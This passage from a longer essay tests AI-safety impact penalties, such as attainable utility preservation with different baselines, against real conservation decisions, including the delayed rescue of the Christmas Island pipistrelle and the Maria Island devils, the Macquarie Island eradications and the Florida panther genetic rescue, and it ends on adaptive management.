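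In *Reflections on Environmental Decision Making*, the computer scientist Dietterich recommends a chance constraint, which is a limit on the probability of a bad outcome. He had worked on controlling tamarisk, a plant that invades river networks. The cost of control was easy to estimate, but nobody could put a dollar value on a species' extinction. With a chance constraint, nobody has to, because the planner spends as little as possible while keeping the probability of extinction within 100 years at or below 1 percent. People still have to choose the 1 percent, but they can debate it without knowing anything about deviation measures, which they would need to understand to debate a β of 24.

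For any one decision, a penalty can often have the same effect as a limit on risk. Lindner and colleagues explain that the penalty weight corresponds to an implied constraint. With decrease-only AUP, a β of 200 blocks the island rescue whenever the snail's risk is above 1 percent, just as a 1 percent limit would. The two differ when the reward changes. If the rescue would save ten species worth 1 each, the same β allows a risk of up to 10 percent, while the limit stays at 1 percent. People who would accept more risk to save ten species should prefer the penalty.

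A limit can also leave the planner with no permitted option. If moving the bird has a 5 percent chance of destroying the snail, and leaving it means the bird will certainly go extinct, both choices break a 1 percent limit that covers both species. A limit also gives the planner no reason to reduce risk further once the limit is met. The planner would accept a 0.9 percent risk to save a dollar, and 100 separate decisions like that would carry a 60 percent chance of at least one extinction. A designer could reduce both problems by setting the limit for the whole program and adding a penalty for risk below it.

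In *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) compared maximizing reward with keeping to limits. In their model, an environment is either prosperous or degraded. High pressure on it yields more reward but can cause it to collapse, after which it yields none until it recovers. They call a policy *optimal* if it has the highest discounted value, *sustainable* if its value never falls below an acceptable minimum in any state it eventually visits, and *safe* if it never leads to the degraded state.

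A fishing policy can be optimal without being sustainable or safe. Suppose heavy fishing earns 1 a year while the stock is healthy and has a 2 percent annual chance of causing a collapse. Light fishing earns 0.5 and is safe. A collapsed stock has a 2 percent chance of recovering each year, the discount factor is 0.95, and the acceptable minimum is 0.3. Expressed as an average yearly income, heavy fishing is worth 0.77 from the healthy state, so it is optimal. After a collapse it is worth 0.21, which is below the minimum, so it is neither sustainable nor safe. In the long run, the stock would be collapsed half the time. A reachability penalty with no discount for time wouldn't change the advice at any β, because the stock always recovers eventually.

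Barfuss and colleagues found that the three standards agreed for about 45 percent of all possible settings of their model. Where they disagreed, the most common result was a policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. These results describe model settings, not real ecosystems, but they show that the conflict doesn't depend on one contrived example.

A safe policy can also provide too little. If the fishing community needed at least 0.6 a year, light fishing would be safe but wouldn't support them. In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) gave a climate-policy planner both kinds of limit, a maximum for carbon in the atmosphere and a minimum for economic output. Its options included no extra management (the default), carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. In two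 simplified models of the world, it found policies that stayed within both limits.

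## Test the penalty on rescues that were delayed

The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat, died out in 2009 after the Australian government spent months considering whether to capture the last few for breeding. Managers had to choose between a risky rescue and waiting, so the case can show whether an impact penalty would have prevented the delay or made it worse.

### The pipistrelle, from 1984 to August 2009

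The bat lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory of 135 square kilometers in the Indian Ocean. It was common in 1984, but surveys in 1994 and 1998 found that it was declining. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) puts the decline between 1994 and 2005 at more than 80 percent. A government assessment in 2005 forecast that the bat would be extinct by 2008 if the trend continued.

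In September 2006 the government's scientific committee on threatened species recommended listing the bat as critically endangered. Martin and colleagues treat this as the first proposal for captive breeding. But according to the minutes, reproduced in the Christmas Island Expert Working Group's *List of Appendices*, the committee wanted money to go first toward finding or stopping the cause of the decline. It named captive breeding only as one of several radical steps that might be taken "if necessary". Woinarski, Garnett and colleagues (2017), in *The contribution of policy, law, management, research, and advocacy failings*, date the appeal for captive breeding to 2008 and January 2009.

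Researchers estimated in early 2007 that 500 to 1,000 Christmas Island pipistrelle bats remained. By January 2009 the estimate had fallen to fewer than 20. Bat specialist Lindy Lumsden recommended capturing any that she and her colleagues could still catch and breeding them on the island for ten years, at a cost of A$4.9 million. Mongabay's *Extinction of Christmas Island pipistrelle bat predicted in less than six months* (2009) reported that she already feared there would be too few left to catch.

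When the committee met again on 3 February, it concluded that extinction in the wild was "almost inevitable", but it worried about a "highly experimental" breeding program with very few founders. It recommended first testing capture and care on a common relative from the Australian mainland, with results expected within three months. Peter Garrett, the environment minister, accepted this advice and said an immediate program carried "unacceptably high risks". Michael Pennay of the Australasian Bat Society told The Independent that the pipistrelle would be extinct before the trial produced results.

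By late June the trial had one bat in captivity. On 28 June the expert group Garrett had set up advised him to end the trial and capture pipistrelles as soon as practicable (Beeton, Burbidge and colleagues, 2009, *Revised Interim Report*). The government agreed on 1 July. According to Scientific American's *Last chance to save the Christmas Island bat fails*, eight scientists and a group of volunteers then spent four weeks on the island without catching anything. They detected only one bat, and recorded its last call on 26 August.

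### What each baseline would have penalized

Suppose the government had been advised by a planning tool that used AUP, with keeping the pipistrelle in existence as its one auxiliary goal. Assume that capture had a 60 percent chance of saving the species in 2006, a 20 percent chance in January 2009 and none by August 2009, and that the bat was certain to die out otherwise. These chances are invented, since nobody knows what an earlier attempt would have achieved. The table shows the deviation, before multiplying by β, for a tool that starts work at each date. Waiting in 2006 means waiting until January 2009, and waiting in January 2009 means waiting until August.

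| Baseline and type of penalty | Capture in 2006 | Wait in 2006 | Capture in January 2009 | Wait in January 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, either type | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Inaction or existing management, decrease-only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction or existing management, absolute | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Only the starting-state baseline gives the tool an incentive to act quickly. Even with that baseline, a tool installed in January 2009 would not count anything lost between 2006 and its installation.

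With an inaction baseline, waiting incurs no penalty, so an absolute penalty applies only to the rescue. If the tool values a living bat at 1, the penalty rises in proportion to the expected reward, so any β above 1 blocks capture at both dates, however likely capture is to succeed.

The decrease-only penalty is zero in all four cases, so the advice depends entirely on the tool's goal. A tool meant to save the pipistrelle would have recommended capture in 2006 and again in 2009. A tool meant to protect as many of the island's species as possible on a given budget might have rejected capture. Beeton and colleagues estimated in June 2009 that breeding the bats and returning them to the wild would cost A$5.6 million to A$6.9 million, excluding the cost of controlling whatever was killing them. The committee's chair had already questioned spending large sums on single species when the whole ecosystem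 was in decline. The decrease-only penalty would therefore have neither caused nor prevented the delay.

Using existing management as the baseline gives the same result as using inaction only if the tool forecasts the decline correctly. In 2006 managers were monitoring the bats, putting up roost boxes and poisoning invasive ants. Woinarski and colleagues note that the 2004 recovery plan assumed its measures would work. A tool built on this assumption would have had a surviving bat population in its baseline, so it would have penalized any harm that capture did to that population but not penalized waiting. In 2006 the harm would have been slight, because capture would have removed only a few founders from a population of hundreds. By January 2009 a rescue meant taking nearly every bat left, but by then hardly anyone expected the bats to recover by themselves.

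That forecast also weakens the minister's argument about risk. If the bats had, say, a 2 percent chance of surviving in the wild without help, capture could reduce the species' chance of survival by at most 2 percentage points, even if every captured bat died. Capture looks much riskier when deaths are measured against the number of bats alive that day, but waiting was also dangerous by that standard. A planning tool that applied the same baseline to both choices would have exposed this inconsistency, whatever the size of its penalty. This argument leaves out the cost of the program and the welfare of the captured animals. It also doesn't address Garrett's other reason for waiting, that a trial might make the rescue more likely to succeed.

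### Whether more study was worth the delay

In 2006, the committee's first choice was to research the cause of the decline. That research was necessary before anyone could safely return bats to the wild, but not before capturing some. With hundreds of bats left, managers could have taken founders into captivity and continued the research on the rest.

The cause was very hard to establish. In 2009 Beeton and colleagues favored an explanation in which invasive ants killed the island's red crabs, leaf litter built up, and giant centipedes multiplied and ate roosting bats. They thought there was little direct evidence that wolf snakes, another introduced predator, were responsible. The Invasive Species Council's *Extinct* reports that Woinarski's 2018 book found the evidence consistent with wolf snakes as the cause, but also offered a more complex explanation involving several threats. Waiting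 to find the cause before capturing any bats would have delayed capture until at least nine years after they were gone.

A trial of capture and care on a related species would have been sensible in 2006. The population had fallen by 80 percent from 1994 to 2005, an average of about 14 percent a year, so at that rate it would have lost about one bat in seven during a year-long trial. But it then fell from 500–1,000 bats in early 2007 to at most 20 two years later, a loss of at least 80 to 86 percent a year. At that rate, it would lose a third or more of the remaining bats during a three-month trial. The committee could not have known in 2006 that the decline would speed up so much, since it had only measures of relative abundance, but in February 2009 it had both population estimates.

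Lumsden had warned that the bat would probably be extinct within six months. Suppose there was an even chance that the last bats would be beyond rescue by the time managers had finished the trial and acted on it. The trial would then have needed to at least double the chance of a successful rescue to be worth the wait.

Whether it could have done so depended on how much people already knew about keeping such bats, and they disagreed. Garrett said that the committee knew of no captive breeding program for microbats anywhere. Lumsden's January report had concluded that enough was known to proceed, and Martin and colleagues point out that people had kept related pipistrelles for 40 years. A specialist who later advised the expert group said that four species of insectivorous bat had bred to the third generation in Australia. Another, Chris Tidemann, had struggled to hand-feed the Christmas Island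 bats in the 1980s. On the information available in February, the trial was worth running only if the pessimists were right about husbandry and the trial could solve the problem quickly. Nobody knew then that the mainland bats would be so hard to catch, so the trial's failure isn't evidence that the decision was unreasonable.

A study of whether the pipistrelle was a separate species could have changed the decision. In February 2009 committee members still questioned whether it was the same as a bat found in Indonesia. If it was, its disappearance from Christmas Island would not have been the extinction of a species, and the expert group said it would probably have given different advice. Confirmation that the bat was distinct arrived on 20 June, eight days before the group recommended capture. But answering this question had been one of the three main objectives of the 2004 recovery plan,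 and managers could have done so while there were still hundreds of bats. They could also have captured bats first and released them if the answer made the rescue unnecessary.

The main reason to wait for that answer was to save money. That was a weak reason to delay the first stage, because the expert group proposed spending only A$100,000 on capture and temporary care before reviewing the program.

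### The parrot, the condor and the po'ouli

Martin and colleagues compare the pipistrelle with the orange-bellied parrot, which breeds in Tasmania and winters on the southern Australian mainland. By the mid-1980s fewer than 150 of the parrots were left in the wild. A recovery team of government agencies, scientists and volunteers formed in 1983, and a trial captive population followed in 1986. In March 2010 the team's analysis showed that the parrot would probably disappear from the wild within three to five years. The team decided to strengthen the captive population, and within a day work began on capturing two young birds as new founders. The team drafted an action plan within three weeks and took in another 21 young birds during the next breeding season. In 2011 more than 170 birds were in captivity.

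Martin and colleagues write that the parrot would "almost certainly" have followed the pipistrelle to extinction without this quick decision. That seems too strong, since about 170 parrots were already in captivity in 2009. The new birds added genetic diversity to a captive population, and people had known how to breed the parrots for over 20 years. The better comparison with the pipistrelle is the decision to start a captive population in 1986, when there was still time to learn how to breed them.

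The parrot is also a real example of the zoo loophole. Because there were captive birds, a penalty based only on whether each species could still be saved would have assigned close to zero to waiting in 2010, whichever baseline the designer chose. Managers still had good reason to worry about the wild population, because they had released 264 captive-bred parrots at a former breeding site between 1994 and 2006 without re-establishing a population there. For the penalty to favor acting over waiting, the designer would have needed a separate auxiliary goal for keeping parrots in the wild.

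The California condor shows how that goal should work. The species had fallen from 150 birds to 27 over about 60 years, and by 1987 managers had captured every remaining condor. A penalty based on the number of birds in the wild would then have been at its maximum. AUP would have measured whether a wild population was still possible, and capture improved the chances of that if managers could later release the offspring. By 2010 there were 195 condors in captivity, and managers had released 188 into the wild. In the 1980s the tool would have had to forecast that releases would work. That forecast would have been harder to justify for the pipistrelle, because nobody knew which threat to remove from the island.

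Managers of the po'ouli, a Hawaiian honeycreeper, waited until only three birds remained before deciding to capture them. Their attempts to start a captive population failed, and the species died out. With an inaction baseline, each year of waiting would again have incurred no penalty, even as the chance of a rescue shrank.

### Limits of the evidence

Martin and colleagues mainly blame governance for the loss of the pipistrelle. The people who knew most about the bat had no authority to act, and nobody was accountable for delay. Martin and colleagues do not argue that a precautionary doctrine stopped the rescue. Garrett's reference to "unacceptably high risks" suggests that caution played some part, however, and Martin and colleagues also mention caution in the po'ouli's case. They accept that the government might have been right to let the pipistrelle go extinct and spend the money on other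 species, but Martin told Mongabay that no such decision was apparent.

If governance was the main problem, better advice might have changed little. In Australian Geographic's *The first irretrievable failure of the EPBC Act* (the Act is Australia's main environmental law), Woinarski says that many biologists could see in 2002 and 2003 that the bat would be extinct around 2009, and told their superiors. Woinarski was recalling this years later, and the 2004 recovery plan did not propose captive breeding. But the minister did have a clear recommendation to capture the bats in January 2009, and a planning tool that agreed with Lumsden would have given him one more recommendation to overrule.

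Capture might also have failed at either date. Woinarski and colleagues write that the appeal of 2008 and 2009 "may or may not have come too late". Beeton and colleagues wanted at least three females and two males before the government invested in breeding. They calculated that if every adult female had one young a year, two founding females would have become 5 to 28 females after ten years, depending on survival. Managers did try to collect founders of the Christmas Island forest skink in 2009, but they caught only three, all female, and the last died in 2014. By contrast, *Final Report of the Christmas Island Expert Working Group* (Beeton, Burbidge and colleagues, 2010) found that the island's blue-tailed skink was already breeding successfully in captivity.

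The people who wrote these accounts were also involved in the events. Lumsden is one of Martin's co-authors, and Woinarski served on both the scientific committee and the expert group. Their involvement makes the chronology more reliable, but it also gives them a stake in the explanation.

Four species that became well known because of their outcomes can't show how often delay is fatal. People remember the pipistrelle partly because its extinction has an exact date, while a species that recovers during a delay leaves little to investigate. In June 2009 Beeton and colleagues listed Lister's gecko, a less famous Christmas Island species, as extinct because nobody had recorded one since 1987. Park staff caught one alive that September, a few weeks after the last pipistrelle was detected.

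## Test the penalty on interventions that went ahead

The Australian government delayed capturing the pipistrelles until none were left to catch. Managers on Maria Island, on Macquarie Island and in Florida went ahead with drastic interventions, each of which made a change that may be irreversible. A useful penalty would have discouraged the interventions people came to regret and allowed the rest.

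### Devils on Maria Island

A contagious facial cancer has greatly reduced the number of Tasmanian devils. In 2012 the Tasmanian government began releasing healthy devils on Maria Island, which covers 116 square kilometers off the state's east coast, so that the species would survive even if the disease killed every devil elsewhere in Tasmania. This managed relocation put other animals at risk, so it is the closest real case to the bird and the snail.

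Government officials had predicted in a 2011 report that the devils would harm the island's little penguins and shearwaters, according to Live Science's *Tasmanian devils wipe out colony of little penguins in major conservation backfire*. Gizmodo mentions several government reports that raised the possibility. The conservation group BirdLife Tasmania put the penguin population at around 3,000 breeding pairs in 2012. The Independent reported that none were left by 2021.

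ACAP's *Cats, possums and devils* summarizes more careful evidence about the short-tailed shearwater. (ACAP is an international agreement to protect albatrosses and petrels.) Researchers surveyed shearwater burrows on Maria Island from 2013 to 2016 and, for comparison, monitored a colony on a nearby island without land predators. Feral cats and introduced brushtail possums were already eating the Maria Island birds when the devils arrived. The devils preyed on the possums and competed with the cats, so total predator activity at the colonies fell. But the shearwaters kept declining, and within four years of the devils' arrival the surveyed colonies were empty. A model that tracked only total predator activity would have forecast an improvement.

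The shearwaters seem to have been declining already, so the devils may not have caused all of their loss. The evidence on the penguins is just two counts, one before the devils arrived and one after, but a new predator is by far the most likely reason for 3,000 pairs to disappear in nine years.

The release also had benefits. The University of Sydney (2022) reported that the insurance population, spread over more than 37 zoos and Maria Island, was as genetically robust as the wild one. The zoos hold devils too, so it is hard to say how much the island added. BirdLife wanted the devils removed from the island, but the government said they were still an important part of its program. Managers could probably trap them all, since most attempts to remove vertebrates from islands succeed, but the penguins might not return.

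### Cats, rabbits and poison on Macquarie Island

Macquarie Island lies about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica. Cats arrived with sealers in the early nineteenth century and rabbits about 60 years later. By the 1970s the cats were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year, and the rabbits had repeatedly stripped the vegetation. In 1978 managers began releasing myxoma, a virus that kills rabbits, and the plants recovered over the next two decades. Managers then turned to the cats and removed the last one in 2000.

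The rabbits multiplied again. Innovations Report's *While the cat's away* reports an estimate, based on satellite images, that nearly 40 percent of the island had changed by 2007. *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, 2009) attributes the damage to the removal of the cats.

Dowding, Murphy and colleagues replied the same year in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, arguing that the virus mattered more. Its only manufacturer made a last batch in October 2000, which managers spread over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. Rabbits had established themselves when cats were already present, and they were abundant in the 1970s, when nobody was controlling cats. Bergstrom and colleagues had calculated that the cats could eat 4,000 to 13,700 rabbits, but Dowding and colleagues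 pointed out that 2,000 surviving females could produce almost 40,000 young in a year.

In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues then repeated their analysis with yearly figures on how many rabbits managers had infected. They treated the virus as almost absent after 2002, when the last batch expired. Removing the cats still accounted for about 20,000 extra rabbits by one set of counts and 40,000 by another, while the virus figures made little difference. They answered the argument from history by pointing out that seabirds had once been plentiful enough to feed the cats, but by 1997 the cats were living mainly on rabbits and so could have been limiting rabbit numbers.

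The cats probably kept rabbit numbers down to some degree, but how much is uncertain. The new analysis covers only 16 years on one island, and the number of rabbits infected by hand is a poor measure of how well the disease then spread. Blood samples from 2004 showed that many living rabbits had been exposed to the virus and survived. Because the cats and the virus disappeared at nearly the same time, no analysis of these counts can fully separate their effects. Both sides also have a stake in the answer. One of Dowding's co-authors, Keith Springer, worked for the agency that had removed the cats.

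The two groups agree that the cats had to be removed. Grey petrels were nesting on the island again by May 2000, after an absence of more than 80 years, and other seabirds followed. The groups also agree that managers mentioned a possible increase in rabbits in their 1996 plan for removing the cats. Dowding and colleagues stress that the plan included money for the virus. Bergstrom and colleagues reply that the plan has only one sentence on the increase, and that managers were mainly concerned that cats would eat more seabirds if they had fewer rabbits to eat.

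The next intervention was meant to be permanent. In 2007 the Tasmanian and federal governments committed A$24.7 million to eradicating the island's rabbits, rats and mice with poisoned bait dropped from helicopters. Planners expected scavenging birds to die from eating the bait or poisoned rabbits. *Non-Target Species Management for the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* (Springer and Carmichael, 2012) explains that they had decided short-term deaths were acceptable if no species' long-term population was at serious risk.

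Bad weather stopped the first attempt in 2010 after helicopters had covered about a tenth of the island. Field workers found 960 dead birds. The governments ordered a review, which concluded that abandoning the project would do more harm than continuing. The review compared continuing with stopping, as an inaction baseline requires.

Before trying again, managers released a different rabbit virus, which killed 80 to 90 percent of the rabbits, so there were far fewer poisoned carcasses for birds to eat. In 2011 they baited the whole island twice. In *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*, Springer (2016) reports 1,464 dead birds, or 0.11 per hectare, compared with 0.93 the year before. Hunters with dogs were ready for more than a hundred surviving rabbits, but there were only 13. In 2014 managers declared the island free of all three pests.

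These counts include only the carcasses that people found. About 760 were giant petrels. ACAP's *Northern and Southern Giant Petrels expected to bounce back on Macquarie Island* reports that the populations of both species fell by 30 percent. The breeding population of the northern species has since returned to its earlier level, according to the NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *Book of Hope case study*, which also reports that BirdLife Australia moved eight kinds of seabird to lower threat categories in 2016 because conditions on the island had improved.

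Brown skuas did worse. Hundreds died from the poison, and the survivors lost the rabbits that had been a major part of their diet for over a century. NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *How rabbit eradication has impacted the brown skua population on Macquarie Island* reports that the number of nests fell by almost half before partially recovering. In October 2026 Australia confirmed its first cases of H5N1 bird flu there, in an elephant seal and a kelp gull, according to The Straits Times' *Australia confirms first H5N1 bird flu case on sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island* (2026). A starting-state baseline would wrongly penalize the eradication for birds that die of flu.

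### Texas pumas in Florida

By the early 1990s only 20 to 30 adult Florida panthers remained, the last breeding pumas in the eastern United States. Many had kinked tails, and some males had heart defects, poor sperm or undescended testicles, all signs of inbreeding. In 1995 managers released eight female pumas from Texas, aiming for a population with about 20 percent Texas ancestry. The plan restored an old connection, since pumas had once bred across the whole region between the two states. But critics worried that Texas genes would swamp whatever was distinctive about the Florida animals.

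Five of the eight females bred. *The Genetic Rescue of the Florida Panther* (Pimm, Dollar and Bass, 2006) found that kittens with Texas ancestry were about three times as likely to reach adulthood as purebred ones. *Genetic Restoration of the Florida Panther* (Johnson, Onorato and colleagues, 2010) reported that panther numbers had tripled, a standard measure of genetic variation had doubled, and signs of inbreeding had become less common.

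Some of that growth might have come simply from adding eight breeding females to a tiny population. Hostetler, Onorato and colleagues (2013), in *A Cat's Tale*, used survival and breeding records to estimate what would have happened without the release. The population was growing by about 4 percent a year, and they calculated that it would otherwise have shrunk by 5 percent a year, mainly because fewer kittens would have survived. They put the chance of falling below ten panthers by 2010 at 9.8 percent with the release and 44.5 percent without it. The second figure is very uncertain, ranging from about 3 to 94 percent.

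Wildlife agencies estimated in 2017 that the breeding range held 120 to 230 panthers. The population is still vulnerable. WGCU reported 16 known deaths in 2026 by December 2, or 7 to 13 percent of the 2017 estimate (*Florida panther death toll rises to 16. Another death in Collier reported*, 2026). Dougherty describes the panthers' genetic diversity as still low, so they may need more animals from other populations (*UCF Researcher Investigates How Florida Deer and Panthers Respond to Environmental Change*, 2026).

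Managers had removed the last of the Texas females from the wild by 2003, but nobody can now remove their genes from the population. The panthers' gene pool was already mixed in 1995, however. People had released captive pumas with Central American ancestry in the Everglades in the 1950s and 1960s, and the descendants of those pumas had bred with some of the panthers.

### How a penalty would have scored them

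Nobody has published impact scores for these interventions. The table below is an illustration based on the histories above and made with hindsight. Macquarie Island has two rows because removing the cats and removing the rabbits and rodents were separate decisions.

Each intervention has two auxiliary goals, worth 1 each. The deviation is the average change in the chance of meeting them, assuming that nobody intervenes again. "Inaction" means that existing management continues. For the devils, suppose that the release raised the species' chance of survival from 90 to 98 percent (both figures are invented). For the panthers, survival means that the population stays at ten or more animals until 2010, and the chances of this come from estimates by Hostetler and colleagues.

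| Intervention | Auxiliary goals | Starting state, decrease-only | Starting state, absolute | Inaction, decrease-only | Inaction, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release devils on Maria Island | Devils survive; penguins nest on the island | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Remove cats from Macquarie Island | Grey petrels nest on the island; tall grassland survives | 0.50 | 1 | 0 or 0.50 | 0.50 or 1 |
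| Remove rabbits and rodents from Macquarie Island | Tall grassland recovers; rabbits live on the island | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Release Texas pumas in Florida | Panthers survive; no Texas ancestry | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The inaction scores for removing the cats depend on why the rabbits multiplied. If the cats had been keeping rabbit numbers low, removing the cats destroyed the grassland, and the decrease-only score is 0.50. If the rabbits would have multiplied anyway once the virus ran out, the grassland was lost in the baseline too, and the score is 0. A starting-state baseline avoids this dispute because it penalizes the damage whatever the cause. With an inaction baseline, ecologists would have to agree on the cause before anyone could know the right penalty, and on Macquarie Island they still disagree after the event.

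Suppose a planning tool earns reward only for the intended benefit: a higher chance that devils or panthers survive, the return of the petrels, or the recovery of the grassland. With the decrease-only penalty, an inaction baseline and a β of 1, the tool rejects the devil release because the gain is only 0.08 and the penalty is 0.50. It approves the other three interventions, though the panther release passes only narrowly, with a gain of 0.35 against a penalty of 0.28. Any β between 0.16 and 1.25 gives the same four answers.

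The absolute penalty is less helpful. At a β of 1 it blocks the panther release, partly because it penalizes the increase in the panthers' chance of survival. The tool also scores removing the rabbits and rodents the same as leaving them, because the penalty counts the grassland's recovery as a deviation as large as the loss of the rabbits.

These results favor the decrease-only penalty, but they depend heavily on the choice of goals. If the goals were the survival of each species, which looked like the most suitable measure for a conservation adviser, the devil release would get a penalty of 0, because little penguins are common elsewhere in Australia and New Zealand. A penalty could have protected the Maria Island colony only if the designer had given that colony its own goal. For interventions on islands, the list of goals therefore has to include local populations, which makes it much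 longer.

The scores would also change if the model allowed for later action by managers. They could reintroduce rabbits to Macquarie Island, so even an eradication is reversible in that sense, although nobody would want to reverse it. It is less clear whether the loss of Maria Island's little penguins could be reversed. They might return from other colonies once the devils were gone, as several petrels have recolonized Macquarie Island from nearby rocks that rats never reached, but that is only an analogy. The Texas genes are the only change that no later action could undo, so the model would give the panther release the largest penalty, even though it probably did the most good for the animals it affected.

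Neither version penalizes temporary losses much. Northern giant petrels recovered within about a decade, so a penalty based on the final state doesn't count the hundreds that died, and it would give a tool no reason to suggest ways to reduce such deaths. Reviewers took those deaths seriously after the 2010 baiting, and the changes that followed reduced the death rate per hectare by nearly 90 percent.

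### What a model of the time would have contained

All of these scores use hindsight. A real tool would have had to rely on what people knew when they made each decision.

| Effect | Foreseen? | What managers knew |
|---|---|---|
| Devils kill seabirds on Maria Island | Yes | Officials had reported the risk by 2011. |
| Rabbits increase after the cats are gone | Yes, but not by how much | Managers mentioned it in their 1996 plan. |
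| The myxoma virus becomes unavailable | No | Managers had budgeted for further supplies. |
| Bait kills scavenging birds | Yes | Planners had assessed it before the project started. |
| Texas genes spread among the panthers | Yes | This was the purpose of the release. |

The clearest gap is the virus, whose release was a management decision rather than an ecological process. A good model of the island's food web in 1996 could have included cats, rabbits, grass and seabirds and still assumed that managers would keep releasing myxoma every year. Under that assumption, the rabbits stay scarce and the grassland survives, so the penalty for removing the cats is 0 whatever the weight β. Raising β therefore can't protect against side effects the designer doesn't know about.

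A model can also include an effect but assign it too low a probability. Officials knew that devils might harm the penguins, but that is a much weaker claim than a forecast that every pair would disappear. At a β of 1, the tool in the example recommends the release whenever the modeled chance of losing the colony is below 16 percent. If the biologists who supplied the estimate had said 10 percent, which would not have sounded reckless, the penalty would not have changed the recommendation.

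The table doesn't show that managers foresee most harms. When something goes wrong, people go back to old plans and find the warnings in them. Harm that nobody expected may go unrecorded because nobody is looking for it. Springer writes that a lack of money has hampered systematic study of how Macquarie Island is changing now that its pests are gone. On Maria Island, researchers noticed the surprising drop in total predator activity only because they were watching the colonies as the devils spread.

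### Whether more models or more goals would have helped

When a model is uncertain, researchers can run many versions of it and pool the results. Raymond, McInnes and colleagues (2010), in *Qualitative modelling of invasive species eradication on subantarctic Macquarie Island*, did this by simulating the rabbit and rodent eradication in a large number of possible food webs. They knew too little about the island's food web to trust any single version, and they thought it was often impractical or unwise to delay action while collecting more data.

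The pooled forecasts were fairly consistent in predicting that native species would generally still suffer if only one or two of the three pests were removed, and that the tall grassland and the seabirds would recover if all three were. The researchers also warned that the mice might survive and that two non-native birds, redpolls and starlings, might increase once the mammals were gone, possibly at the expense of insects and plants. The mice did not survive, and the recovery so far fits the main forecast. This is encouraging evidence for the method, but it comes from one island, and the forecasts covered only the direction of change, not its size.

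A penalty could average the deviation over all the models in the same way. Suppose that in 1996 cats kept rabbit numbers down in half of the plausible food webs, and the designer had considered a future without the virus. The average deviation for removing the cats would have been 0.25, whereas a single model might have given 0 or 0.50. At a β of 1 the tool would still have recommended removing them, rightly, but the forecasts would have shown managers that the grassland was at risk, and they might have started looking sooner for another way to control rabbits. Bergstrom and colleagues think managers would have made a much greater effort if they had anticipated how many rabbits there would be.

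But averaging only accounts for disagreements that someone has built into the models. A thousand food webs that all include a yearly release of myxoma would all be wrong in the same way once the virus was no longer available. Raymond and colleagues varied how species interact, but the designer would also have had to vary whether managers could still buy the virus.

Using the worst forecast instead of the average misses the same thing, and it would also tend to make the tool recommend waiting. With enough models, almost every intervention does terrible damage in at least one of them. Doing nothing does too, but a penalty measured against an inaction baseline doesn't count that damage.

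Another option is a broad set of auxiliary goals, which might have worked on Maria Island. If the model had predicted harm to the shearwaters and overlooked the penguins, a goal for the shearwaters would have produced a penalty for the same release. The model has to predict only one of the losses an action causes, as long as one of the goals covers that loss.

The penalty would have failed on Macquarie Island. Rabbits caused all the losses there, and a model that predicted they would stay scarce would have predicted none of those losses. Averaging over more goals would not have helped, because the predicted loss for each would also have been zero.

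Broad goals also have a drawback, because they protect things people want to get rid of. If a designer gave every animal and plant population on Macquarie Island its own goal, and there were 100 populations, eradicating rabbits, rats and mice would have a deviation of 0.03. The penalty would then block a project worth 1 only if β were above 33. With 100 goals for Maria Island, losing the penguins would have a deviation of 0.01, and blocking the introduction of devils would require a β above 8. A weight between 8 and 33 would therefore correctly allow the eradication and block the introduction, so the drawback is tolerable here. The problem would be worse on an island with more pests and fewer native species.

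For effects missing from every model, the designer could use the record of similar interventions, such as Ricciardi and Simberloff's figure of at least 15 percent for harm by mammals moved within a continent. The designer could apply that rate to any relocated mammal, whether or not the model included a species it could harm. For the devils, the penalty would have been at least 0.075 at a β of 1, just short of the 0.08 needed to block the release, and the record for moves to remote islands is worse. No comparable record exists for a supplier that stops making a virus.

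## Use staged and reversible management

An impact penalty can't cover an effect the model leaves out, such as the end of the myxoma supply on Macquarie Island. Managers can also guard against such surprises by acting in steps small enough to stop or undo, and watching what happens after each step before taking the next.

### Learning by managing

In adaptive management, managers write down rival explanations of how an ecosystem works and predict what should happen if each is true. They then act, monitor the result, and put more trust in the explanations that fit it before they choose their next action. The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues described this approach in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and Carl Walters developed much of the theory in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986).

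In *passive* adaptive management, managers do whatever looks best at the time and learn from the result as a by-product. In *active* adaptive management, they choose an action partly to learn from it. Suppose managers have 20 years to protect a seabird colony from rats. Trapping saves 50 chicks a year. A new bait is equally likely to save 20 or 70 a year, and one season would show which. The bait's average is only 45, so passive managers would choose traps every year and never find out. Active managers would try the bait for one season, saving 5 fewer chicks on average that year. Half the time, they would then save 20 more chicks than with traps in each of the 19 remaining years, so the trial gains 185 chicks on average. This is the same kind of benefit as quasi-option value, except that the information comes from acting instead of waiting.

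Few programs have worked this way. In 1997 Walters reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts that he had taken part in. Seven had led to large-scale experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed. Agencies kept refining their models instead of testing them in the field, or thought the experiments were too expensive or too risky. Some officials resisted because an experiment threatened their own interests, and ecologists disagreed about which species mattered most.

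*Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes three American cases of passive adaptive management. On the Tallapoosa River, managers spent about a decade adjusting the flow below a hydropower dam. To make the calculations possible, modelers reduced a river with many species and users to three states and four flow patterns, and people still disagree about which pattern is right. For horseshoe crabs in Delaware Bay, whose harvest affects migrating shorebirds, the proposed method compared only two models. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting rules since 1995 by updating its confidence in several population models. It has learned from this, but the models omit climate change and are becoming less reliable.

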